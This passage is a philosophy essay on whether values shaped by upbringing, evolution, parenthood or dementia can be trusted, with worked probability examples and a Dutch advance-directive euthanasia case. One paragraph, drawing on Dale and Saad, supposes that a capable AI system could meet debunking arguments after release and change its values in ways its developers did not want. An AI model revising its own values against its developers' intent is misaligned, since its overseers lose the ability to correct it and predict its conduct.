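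Cohen's own training suggested that religion and politics are not special cases, even though people feel so strongly about them. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a statement was analytic (true purely because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or synthetic (true for some more substantial reason). W. V. Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard, denied that anyone could sort truths this way. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he worked hard on Quine's arguments before deciding that they failed. He noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted the distinction, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, and he could not believe that this was an accident.

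### Cohen's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know that you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason to if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people with inherited convictions know, or would readily admit, that they hold them because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than their rivals'.

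It follows that these convictions are irrational. Cohen defended the second premise by saying that your grounds must make your belief more likely than not, and they can't if someone else's grounds make an incompatible belief just as likely.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply that borrows Cohen's title, Boot argues against the third premise. Boot distinguishes what first caused a belief from the reasons that now sustain it. Cohen acquired his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction at Oxford, but his study of Quine sustained it and might have changed his mind. Hume gave up the Presbyterianism he had inherited, and Kant gave up his early views under Hume's influence. Boot also points out that Bohr and Einstein disagreed about physics without either being irrational, so it would be odd to call their students irrational for continuing the disagreement.

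This is a fair point about people who have never examined their convictions. But Cohen had already said he meant convictions that had survived reflection, and the Harvard students had reflected too. Boot also concedes that upbringing influences how people reflect, and therefore thinks it irrational to hold an inherited belief without any doubt.

Cohen kept his convictions partly because he was not sure the argument was sound, although he could not say where it went wrong. He also thought that if a suspect origin disqualified a belief, people would have to give up many theoretical and everyday beliefs along with their religion and politics. He suggested more tentatively that life without such convictions would be bland, which may be a good reason to want convictions but is not evidence that any of them is correct. Loyalty also played a part in his career, and it is not evidence either. A memoir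 published by the British Academy quotes him as saying that his work on Marx reflected gratitude to his parents, his school and the political community that raised him.

Cohen did change some of his other early views. According to New Left Review, singing the Israeli national anthem, and later the Six Day War, softened his anti-Zionism. A stirring anthem is no better evidence for a view than an upbringing is, so a change of mind does not by itself show that a person has escaped irrelevant influences.

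### How much scrutiny is worth

Suppose that a child with Cohen's upbringing has a 90% chance of becoming an egalitarian if egalitarianism is correct, and also a 90% chance if it isn't. Then his becoming an egalitarian is no evidence for or against egalitarianism. If the odds that egalitarianism is correct were even before anyone considered his conviction, they are still even afterwards.

Now suppose he examines the conviction seriously, and that it has a 90% chance of surviving if it is correct and a 60% chance if it is not. If 100 people with correct convictions and 100 with incorrect ones did this, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second would keep their view, so 60% of those who kept it would be right. A second, independent examination of the same quality would raise this to 69%. But if his upbringing taught him the answers to every objection along with the doctrine, an incorrect conviction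 might survive as easily as a correct one, and its survival would then be no evidence that it is correct.

Now suppose that Cohen's imagined brother has examined his own view equally well, that it has also survived, and that one of the two views must be correct. Whichever brother is right, the chance that both views survive is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. So the odds return to even, as Cohen's second premise would suggest.

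But if the brother had abandoned his view after examining it, Cohen would have much better evidence. The chance that Cohen keeps his view and his brother abandons his is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, if Cohen is right, and 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, if he is wrong. That makes it 86% likely that Cohen is right. So people who reject what their parents taught them after examining it provide stronger evidence than those who keep it. A fair count would also have to include people who converted in the opposite direction.

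Nobody has measured these probabilities for a moral conviction, and it is hard to see how anyone could. To find out how often mistaken values survive scrutiny, a researcher would first need to know which values are mistaken.

### Is the problem just disagreement?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also a good reason to hold it. Cohen's choice of university caused his belief without being a reason to hold it, but White doubts that this adds anything to the ordinary problem that intelligent people disagree.

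In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) describes how White defends this doubt. White considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it admitted would come to reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry, but he thinks the best explanations of the worry involve disagreement. For example, Cohen may know that clever philosophers can make a strong case for a false view, and that Harvard's professors disagree with Oxford's.

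Vavova replies that people can have reason to distrust their beliefs even when nobody disagrees with them. If a citizen discovers that a dictator has brainwashed her entire country, she should not be reassured that all her neighbours share her opinions. When two people add up a bill differently, the cause is probably an ordinary slip, and neither needs to suspect an outside influence. Vavova therefore treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence of error. The numerical example supports her, because Cohen's upbringing was already worthless as evidence before his brother was considered.

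### Having reason to think oneself mistaken

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could count herself lucky that her upbringing had led her to it. Vavova tests this response with a thought experiment. A volunteer watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. At home she learns by email that half the volunteers saw subliminal images that primed them to find the data convincing. The researchers will not tell her which half she was in.

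It would be silly for her to reason that, because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have been in the unprimed group. She has a 50% chance of having misread the data, and she can't rule this out by rereading it. The experimenter might in theory have been primed too, but has no particular reason to think so and doesn't need to worry.

From this, Vavova draws the general principle that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not depend on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the more demanding principle that people should lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable.

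Vavova's principle implies that Cohen probably should have been less sure of the analytic/synthetic distinction. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good, even after his years at Oxford. Their students reached opposite conclusions about the distinction, so one university was apparently leading its students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had more reason to trust his own view if Quine had been very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, because the Harvard students would then have been more likely to adopt their teacher's views uncritically.

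The same principle helps explain why propaganda from an interested party is so suspicious. If a Chinese student knows that her government wanted her to trust officials whether or not they were honest, she has a reason to doubt that trust, and the reason doesn't depend on what she thinks of officials. Cohen could likewise ask whether the movement that raised him welcomed awkward questions or punished them.

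Someone who learns where a belief came from does not have to choose between giving it up and keeping it unchanged. Silva (2018) argues in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* that a theist can lose some of her justification for her faith just by learning that it is due to her upbringing. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", where such a discovery does not justify abandoning the belief but does give the person a reason to look into it. Cohen treated Quine's article in much this way.

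### Setting aside every value at once

If people applied the more demanding principle to everything they believe, they would have nothing left to judge their beliefs by. To show that all her values are reliable without relying on any of them, Anna would need some idea of what a reliable value is like, and that idea would have to draw on the values she had set aside. She can question her patriotism because she dislikes being lied to, and on another day she can question that dislike by asking what harm lies do. But if she sets aside her patriotism, her concern for truth and her objection to harm all at once, she can no longer say what would be wrong with the broadcaster.

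Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. He has no independent beliefs he could use to check whether he is reliable, so the demanding principle would require him to lose confidence in all his beliefs. Vavova's principle would not require him to revise any of them, because he has no independent reason to think he is mistaken.

This leniency is awkward in the case of indoctrination. If a cult rebuilt all of a member's convictions around its founder, she would have no independent grounds for doubting him. Vavova limits her principle to mistakes about particular matters and says it implies nothing about the possibility of being wrong about everything. Real cults are rarely so thorough, and a member may still know that other cults exist and that their members feel just as certain as she does.

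### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Upbringings differ, so people can compare them, but all humans share most of their evolutionary history. In *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, Street (2006) argues that this history is a serious problem for realists about value, who think some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude toward them. If natural selection strongly influenced what people value, realists need to explain how that influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

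Realists could say that natural selection had nothing to do with the truth about what is valuable, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values it produced were mostly correct. Or they could say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. This is a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. Parents who loved their children, for example, left more surviving descendants, and would have done so whether or not children are worth loving.

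Some realists think they can answer the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have one adequate reply if a certain normative claim is true and another if it is false. To see how the first reply might work, suppose that pain is bad. Selection made people dislike pain because it usually accompanies injury, so it would have led them to a correct value for reasons unrelated to its correctness.

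This reasoning relies on the belief that pain is bad to show that people are right to hold it, which sounds a little like the volunteer reassuring herself that pet therapy works. But the volunteer could set aside one belief and still reason about the experiment, while a realist who sets aside every value has no way to tell whether selection led people toward the truth or away from it.

Street's supporters can respond that a person can know that her lottery ticket will probably lose without knowing the winning number. Likewise, they can argue, our values are probably wrong, because many sets of values are possible and natural selection gave us ours for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. But the comparison works only if the other possible values were about as likely as ours to be correct, and someone who is confident that torture is bad will not accept that. Neither side can win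 this exchange without assuming something the other denies.

More limited arguments avoid the difficulty. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's argument that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. A person who accepts it still has many values to reason with, and can check whether the argument is fair, for example by asking whether evolution or culture might explain impartial concern just as well.

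### What "correct" means

Cohen's argument also assumes that at most one side of a disagreement about values can be right. The political theorist Brian Barry challenged Cohen's standard of rationality with the example of two people who see the same play and disagree about how good it is. They may agree about its strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, and neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that each can reasonably persist if she thinks her own judgment is better, but that it is odd to persist if she attributes the difference to background. This reply is persuasive if there is a fact about how good the play is, but if there isn't, background may be all anyone could appeal to.

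Realists think there are such facts about values, or at least about moral values. On their view, a value is less trustworthy if the influence that shaped it had nothing to do with those facts.

Street prefers constructivism, the view that what is valuable depends on what would emerge from some process of reflection that begins with people's own attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. A society's attitudes settle what its table manners are, so nobody worries that history might have misled the whole society about them. If values are like this, a reliable value has to be something like one that fits with a person's other values, or one she would still hold after reflecting with full information, rather than one that matches an independent fact.

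On a version of constructivism that starts from each person's own outlook, Cohen's upbringing helped to determine what was correct for him. The numerical example needs changing, because it assumes that the correctness of egalitarianism doesn't depend on what his parents taught him. Cohen and his brother could both be right, so their disagreement would give neither a reason for doubt.

Many people will think this counts too many values as correct. JoJo, the dictator's cruel son, might find after full reflection that cruelty still fits everything else he cares about. Constructivists can reply that few real people are so consistent, or that the right process of reflection would rule cruelty out. The second reply requires defending that process, and Dale and Saad point out that a theory about what makes values correct might itself be open to debunking.

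A value's origin can still matter to a constructivist. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she understood the evolutionary facts behind it. If correct values are those that survive informed reflection, those facts count against her belief. The same could apply to Anna's patriotism if she would give it up on learning that the broadcaster invented its stories. A constructivist who starts from Anna's own outlook could then reject her patriotism even if a realist thought it happened to be correct.

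Dale and Saad argue that anyone choosing values for an AI system has to deal with these debunking arguments. Developers who build a system to satisfy human preferences may also build in biases that evolution produced, such as a tendency to discount animals or digital minds. They could remove some of these values or give them less weight, but would first have to decide which of the arguments are sound. A capable system might also come across such arguments after release and change its values in ways its developers did not want.

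A system built to satisfy human preferences applies a current-values standard, under which Cohen's egalitarianism counts because he holds it, whether or not it is correct. Cohen's question still matters under this standard, because he wanted a more equal society on the grounds that inequality was unjust. If he had become convinced that his brother was right, he would not have wanted anyone to keep satisfying his old view for his sake. Someone who wanted to help him by his own standards would therefore have had a reason to show him Quine's article, or a good defence of inequality, even though it might have changed what he wanted.

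## Becoming a parent and choices that change the chooser's values

Cohen did not choose the upbringing that made him an egalitarian, but adults sometimes choose whether to do something that will probably change what they care about. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He expected to dislike having less time for his friends. But he had watched some new parents come to value time with their child above time with friends, and thought the same might happen to him. Under a current-values standard, he should decide by the values he had then, even though he might spend decades living with the result and judging it by different ones.

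The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had written about such choices in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she called them "big decisions" because they are irreversible and change a person's core. She doubted that the usual standards of rationality apply to them, since the person who lives with the result is in some sense not the one who chose it.

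### Paul's argument

Couples deciding whether to have a child usually try to imagine life with and without one, then choose the life they think they would prefer. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that this is not a rational way to choose. In standard decision theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total, or expected utility. Paul thinks someone without children can't supply the values this calculation needs.

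Paul borrows a thought experiment from Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether she will find it blissful or terrifying. Paul thinks having a first child is just as new an experience. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can only learn what it is like by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A transformative experience is both, so before a woman has a child, she doesn't know what parenthood will be like or what she will care about when she judges it.

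Ordinary uncertainty is easier to handle. A gambler doesn't know which horse will win, but he knows what the winnings are worth to him. Even the cautious rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad requires some idea of how bad each outcome is. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child based on what she thinks it will be like. People can still choose on other grounds, as farmers did when they needed more workers.

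Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In their example, nobody who looks into a mystery box can describe what they experienced, but everyone enjoys it, so it would be reasonable to look. Other critics point out that someone who helped raise a much younger brother already knows a good deal about parenthood.

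Paul answers that a person who relies on other people's reports is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because of statistics about parents' well-being. Her decision does seem bizarre, but partly because she ignores everything she knows about herself. She could combine the statistics with what she knows of her own patience and need for sleep. Paul doubts that researchers know enough about which traits matter to make this work. But Sally could still make a rough estimate, so the argument seems to show that the inputs to an expected utility calculation are unreliable here rather than missing.

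The change in values is a harder problem because more information would not solve it. Even if Sally knew exactly how she would feel as a mother, she would still have to decide whether to judge that life by her present values or by the values she would have then.

### The vampires' recommendation

Asking people who have already changed is of limited help. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. The vampires you consult all recommend it. One, an old friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting, says you would have to become a vampire to understand its value. Paul warns that vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and that Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires.

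Suppose the vampires are honest and the bite makes everyone approve of being a vampire. Their testimony is then excellent evidence that you would approve too, but no evidence that you would be right to, because they would say the same however bad the life was.

Parents' testimony about parenthood is better evidence than the imagined vampires' testimony about being a vampire, because parents disagree about whether the change was good. Some find that the difficulties outweigh the joy, and Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with their lives than other adults, though the findings are mixed. If parenthood simply made people approve of it, we would expect fewer complaints.

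Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally rely on what mothers tell her, but considers the objection that parents may mistake being glad their children exist for evidence that having children was a good choice. Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows that someone can be glad of a choice that wasn't a good one. Deborah has a virus that will very probably cause her child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty if she conceives now, but that poses no risk if she waits three months. If she conceived now, she would love the child and would not wish she'd had the later one instead. Most people would tell her to wait, even though she would be glad of her choice either way. So someone thinking about having children would learn more by asking parents how they spend their days and what they miss than by asking whether they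 are glad they had children.

### How new parents change

Several studies have followed people as they became parents. In a 2018 paper, Lönnqvist and colleagues reported that new mothers' priorities shifted toward conservation values, Schwartz's term for security, conformity and tradition. *Attitudes to work and parenthood* used a Swedish survey that questioned young adults three times. Moving in with a partner and having children changed their attitudes to parenthood and to careers in opposite directions, as we would expect if new parents come to care more about family and less about work.

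Dolan (2025), in *Parenthood linked to shifts in gender ideology, study finds*, reports that women tended to adopt more traditional views about the roles of men and women after childbirth, especially if their husbands already held such views and earned more of the household's income. In British data, women also became more traditional on average, while men did not. But men and women who had held progressive views before the birth both became more traditional.

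Because these studies followed the same people over time, the results can't just reflect traditional people having more children. They support Pettigrew's suspicion that parenthood changes what people care about. But we can't infer from a shift in the average how many people had their core preferences replaced, the kind of change Paul has in mind.

The change in gender attitudes may also have a different cause from a parent's love for her child. Suppose a woman earns less than her husband, finds that a nursery would cost most of her salary, and gives up her job. If she then decides that mothers belong at home, she may have adapted to a lack of options, as Jayamma perhaps did at the brick kiln. She could reasonably trust her new love for her daughter, which comes from knowing her, and still wonder whether she would hold her new opinion about mothers if childcare were free.

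### Callard's aspirants

Callard thinks people usually become parents more gradually than anyone could become a vampire. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that Callard describes people imagining parenthood, learning about it and watching other people's children with an eye to having their own. By the time a couple says "let's go for it", they have already begun to change.

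In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argued that people in this position act on a special kind of reason, a *proleptic reason*, which applies to someone who knows she doesn't yet fully appreciate a value and is trying to appreciate it better. Hartman's review of *Aspiration* describes such reasons as having two faces, one that the person can understand now and one that only her later self will fully see. For example, a woman might keep looking after her niece on Saturdays partly because she enjoys it more than she expected, and partly because she suspects that her sister, who says the girl has changed her life, has found something that she herself only partly understands.

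Callard's aspirant wants to care about children more than she does now, and to do so because they are worth caring about. If she maximized expected utility based on her present desires, she might spend her Saturdays at the cinema instead of with children. A defender of the theory could count her curiosity about parenthood as a present desire, but curiosity would give her no reason to keep spending Saturdays with children once she knew what that was like.

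On Callard's account, some value change is rational from the person's own point of view. At each stage the woman has a reason she can partly explain, and what she learns one Saturday affects whether she comes back the next. If she finds that children bore her, she can stop. Becoming a vampire can't be tried out in this way, and Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, had no say at any stage. Callard also distinguishes aspiration from changing oneself to serve a desire one already has. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of taking a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes.

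Callard and Paul disagree about whether it is rational to grieve over being unable to have children. Paul accepts that the grief is not rational if the person wanted a child for what having one would be like, although it need not be wrong or blameworthy. Callard thinks the grief can be rational, and uses this as an argument for aspiration. Callard's view is more plausible, because someone who has spent years learning to care about being a parent has lost something she partly understands.

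But people can't always tell whether they are aspiring. Thomason gives the example of someone trying to like yoga, who may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Many changes also happen without aspiration. Thomason describes a person who starts exercising early because she has no other free time, and later finds she has become a morning person. A man whose girlfriend becomes pregnant by accident may never have tried to value fatherhood, but few people would distrust his love for his son for that reason.

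Callard also holds that people can aspire only to something good, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. This limits what someone can learn about her own values from the idea of aspiration. A recruit to Heaven's Gate might also have felt that the members had found something he only partly understood, and have worked hard to understand it better. By Callard's definition, he was not aspiring if the group had nothing of value to offer, but he could not have used the definition to find out whether it did.

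### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew's answer also applies to people who have not begun to change. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. He argues that the present self should score each option by a weighted average of how much each self values it, and choose the option with the highest score.

Suppose that Maya rates a childless life at 10 and parenthood at 4, and that if she had a child, she would come to rate parenthood at 12. If she stays childless, her values will not change. Let *w* be the weight she gives her present self and 1 − *w* the weight she gives her later self. Childlessness then scores 10 whatever *w* is. Parenthood scores

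4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*,

which is more than 10 only if *w* is below 0.25. If she weighted the two selves equally, parenthood would score 8 and she should stay childless, even though Maya the parent would value her life more than childless Maya values hers.

Maya may also be unsure how she would change. If she had a one in five chance of still rating parenthood at 4, her later self's average rating would fall from 12 to 10.4, and parenthood would be the better choice only if *w* were below about 0.06. So even someone who gives her future self most of the weight needs good evidence that her values will change.

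The method's result depends heavily on the weights. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew argues that Maya owes some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them, and to past selves who made sacrifices for her. He admits that these duties leave a lot of room for choice, so his theory can permit opposite answers in the same case. Suppose Maya is 38, has had the same values since she was 18 and will live to 88. If every adult year counts equally, her existing values get 20 of the 70 years, a weight of about 0.29, and she should stay childless. If past years don't count, almost all the weight goes to the parent she would become, and she should have a child.

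It is also unclear what it means for the later Maya's 12 to be higher than the present Maya's 10. Two selves may rate outcomes on different scales, just as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and averaging their ratings makes sense only if both use the same scale. Pettigrew rejects the simple solution of giving each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Someone who imagined ever more horrible tortures would keep lowering the bottom of his scale, and so would appear to value lemon ice cream more and more.

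Pettigrew proposes comparing differences instead. Suppose that before having a child, Maya rated parenthood at 4 and a certain lonely life at −4, a gap of 8 points. As a parent, she might judge that her rating of parenthood has risen by as much as that old gap, which would make it 12. A second such judgment, about another outcome, would fix the rest of the scale. This is a reasonable way to compare two selves, but Maya has to decide before she is a parent. She would have to predict these judgments or rely on other parents, who may misremember what they used to care about.

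The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Paul doubts people can make such comparisons and objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as someone else. Someone like Parfit's young Russian socialist, who regards losing his ideals as ceasing to exist, may not see a later self's satisfaction as a benefit to himself.

Another problem is that the formula doesn't account for how the later self got its values. Suppose Maya rates being a vampire at 0, but would rate it at 100 after the bite. Becoming a vampire would score 100(1 − *w*), which is more than 10 whenever *w* is below 0.9. Pettigrew could let her give the vampire very little weight because of what the bite does to people, but then she needs a separate account of which changes are legitimate, which the weighted average doesn't provide.

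### When people would approve either way

Governments that pay parents or advertise contraception also influence these choices. One test of such policies is whether they leave people better off by their own standards. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) discusses this test for nudges, which steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. The test works well if people already know what they want or are struggling with self-control, as when a smoker wants help to quit. It gives no unique answer if they would be content with more than one outcome, or if the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who would be happy with whichever health plan her employer might automatically enrol her in, a cheap one or a more generous one.

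Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the same problem arises for transformative experiences. If a campaign persuaded Maya to have a child, she would say ten years later that she had chosen well, and she would say the same if an opposite campaign had persuaded her to stay childless. Both campaigns would pass a test based on her later approval, just as two political regimes can each win the approval of the citizens who grew up under them.

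Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Life satisfaction surveys are an obvious candidate, but they face Pettigrew's problem of scales. A mother who rates her life 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing by that score as she would have if she had stayed childless.

When a choice changes people's values, their later judgments of it are more informative if they go against that change. If a campaign persuaded thousands of people to have children and most came to regret it, their regret would be strong evidence against the campaign, because they would regret it even though becoming parents had probably made them value parenthood more.

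## Patients whose values changed through dementia or brain stimulation

Unlike Maya, who could choose whether to become a parent, people with Alzheimer's disease do not choose their condition. After a diagnosis, some try to settle in advance what doctors should do once the disease has changed them. Dutch courts considered one such attempt after a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in 2016.

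### The directive and the death

The woman's mother had also had dementia and had spent many years in a nursing home, which the woman found traumatic. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes the two directives she wrote. In the first, soon after her diagnosis, she asked for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, and "when I am still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right", and added that it should happen at her request. Over the following year she told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home. She never asked the doctor to carry it out, and at home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now".

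By the time she entered a nursing home, she was no longer competent to decide about euthanasia. Her husband asked the home's geriatrician to act on the directive. According to *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), a letter from two ministers to the Dutch parliament, the geriatrician observed her over a long period and consulted her family, the nurses and two independent doctors. The woman regularly said she wanted to die, but at other times she said that euthanasia was going too far or that she did not want to die yet. One doctor thought she seemed cheerful. When the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered more than once that it had not got that bad yet.

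The geriatrician put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman pulled back when the geriatrician inserted the drip, and tried to sit up while the lethal drugs were going in. Her family held her down, and the geriatrician finished the injection.

### The acquittal and the Supreme Court

Under Dutch law, a doctor who ends a patient's life commits no punishable offence if, among other conditions, the doctor is satisfied that the request was voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express their will, a written request from when they were competent can replace a spoken one.

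A regional committee that reviews reported cases decided that the geriatrician had broken these rules. The committee thought the two versions of the directive were unclear about whether the woman wanted euthanasia even if she did not ask for it herself, and that the geriatrician should have stopped when the woman reacted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors also took the geriatrician to court, the first prosecution of its kind since the law took effect in 2002.

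The District Court in The Hague acquitted the geriatrician in 2019. It reasoned that the woman's directive would have been pointless if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, since it would only have announced a later request. It also held that the geriatrician did not have to ask the woman whether she still wanted to die, because she could no longer form a will on the matter.

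The procurator general, an independent official at the Supreme Court, then asked the court to clarify the law, in a procedure that could not change the outcome for the geriatrician. In April 2020 the court upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that a doctor may follow a written request from someone with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation and the patient meets all the other legal conditions. The doctor can look beyond the wording to other evidence of what the patient intended. But the doctor may not proceed if the patient's behaviour or statements show that her condition is not the one she described in the request.

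According to Buijsen, a patient's statements do not automatically withdraw her request once she has lost the ability to form a will. A doctor should treat them as evidence about her condition. If she says no, this may show that what she feared has not happened, or that she is not suffering unbearably. Buijsen also criticises the court for relying only on what legislators had said when they passed the law, and thinks it should have considered the rights to life and privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights as well.

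The law on written requests has not changed since. The review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) revised their guidance on directives and dementia in 2020 to follow the ruling, and their *EuthanasieCode* (2026) lists no later change of substance on either subject. Doctors must still try to communicate with the patient, and must establish that she is suffering now, not merely that she has reached the situation she described. Euthanasia based on an earlier written request remains rare. The committees' *Jaarverslag 2025* reports 499 cases of euthanasia for dementia that year, and in 492 of them the patient was still competent. The committees judged 11 cases that relied on an earlier request, compared with two reports of this kind in 2019.

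### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

The disease may not have changed this woman's values. In her directive, she had asked to die once her quality of life became poor enough. When she said that it had not got that bad yet, she may still have been applying the same standard. Or she may have stopped minding the things she had dreaded. Philosophers disagree about what a doctor should do if a patient no longer cares about the reasons for her directive.

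Ronald Dworkin gave authority to the earlier, competent self. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as the interest in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life as a whole good. His main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who seemed remarkably happy. She jumped around at random in the mysteries she read and painted much the same picture again and again. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness.

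Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy required following the document she had signed. On his view, autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo could no longer do that, and signing the document had been her last autonomous decision. She still had her critical interests even though she had forgotten them, just as a father in a coma still has an interest in his children doing well. Dworkin accepted that other people might have reasons to keep a contented woman alive, but he did not think respect for her autonomy could be one of them.

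Dworkin would count the Dutch woman's wish not to spend the end of her life as her mother had as a critical interest, which her later answers would not cancel. But we would still need to know what her earlier self had decided. The District Court's reading keeps the directive from being pointless, but she may have wanted euthanasia only at a moment she had chosen, in which case respecting her earlier self would have meant letting her live.

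In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about giving their lives an overall shape, since many take life one day at a time. She added that a healthy person may know little about what living with dementia is like. Competent patients can change their minds when an illness turns out better than they feared, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to revise her directive. Dresser would therefore give priority to the patient's present experience.

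In the Dutch case, Dresser's approach would mean weighing the woman's good hours against her distress, much of which came from missing her husband. The nursing home would have to try to relieve the distress first, and the directive alone could not justify ending her life. This approach protects patients like Margo from their own mistaken predictions. But in smaller matters it has the uncomfortable implication that a nursing home would have little reason not to serve beef to a devout Hindu who forgot her religion and began to enjoy it.

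Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both sides had underestimated what many patients can still do. In her view, a person values something, rather than merely wanting it, if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it or if her self-esteem depends on it. This resembles Copp's test, and a patient can pass it without remembering her life as a whole. One of her examples was Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who was proud of helping with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". This value was still his, even though he needed help to act on it. Jaworska thinks that carers should follow a patient's present values in such cases, even when they conflict with her old ones.

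The geriatrician told the disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she did not want euthanasia, because dementia had deprived such statements of their significance. On Jaworska's view, this doesn't follow. A woman who can't weigh up euthanasia may still be able to value her husband's visits, and may think life worth living for them. Finding out would have required asking what she still cared about as well as whether she wanted to die. Her answers might have been hard to interpret, since a few conflicting remarks don't show whether a patient has lost her values or is having a bad day. Even healthy people reversed their choices within a single sitting in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

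Jaworska's approach seems the best of the three for patients in the middle stages of the disease, because it doesn't treat everything they say as either a binding decision or a symptom. It helps less at the end, when a patient may have no values left and the choice is again between her directive and her experience. Dutch law considers both at that point, allowing doctors to rely on the earlier request only if the patient is suffering now. They could not lawfully end the life of someone as contented as Margo, whatever she had written.

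### A patient with a switch

In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a 62-year-old man whom doctors could consult both when he was manic and when he was not. He had severe Parkinson's disease and had received deep brain stimulation, which delivers a continuous current through electrodes implanted in the brain. The stimulation relieved his movement disorder but made him manic, and medication could not control the mania. He ran up serious debts. If his doctors turned the stimulation down far enough to end the mania, he became severely disabled again.

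*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer's account, in which doctors considered the patient unable to give informed consent while the stimulator was on. With it off, he could reason about his situation. He could either live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body he could barely move, or keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on, and they committed him to the hospital.

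Kraemer suggests that the patient might have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because she relies on her own interpretation rather than his testimony. A simpler explanation is that he hated being unable to move and accepted the mania to avoid it. His choice shows that he found mania less bad than immobility, not that he endorsed the values he had when manic.

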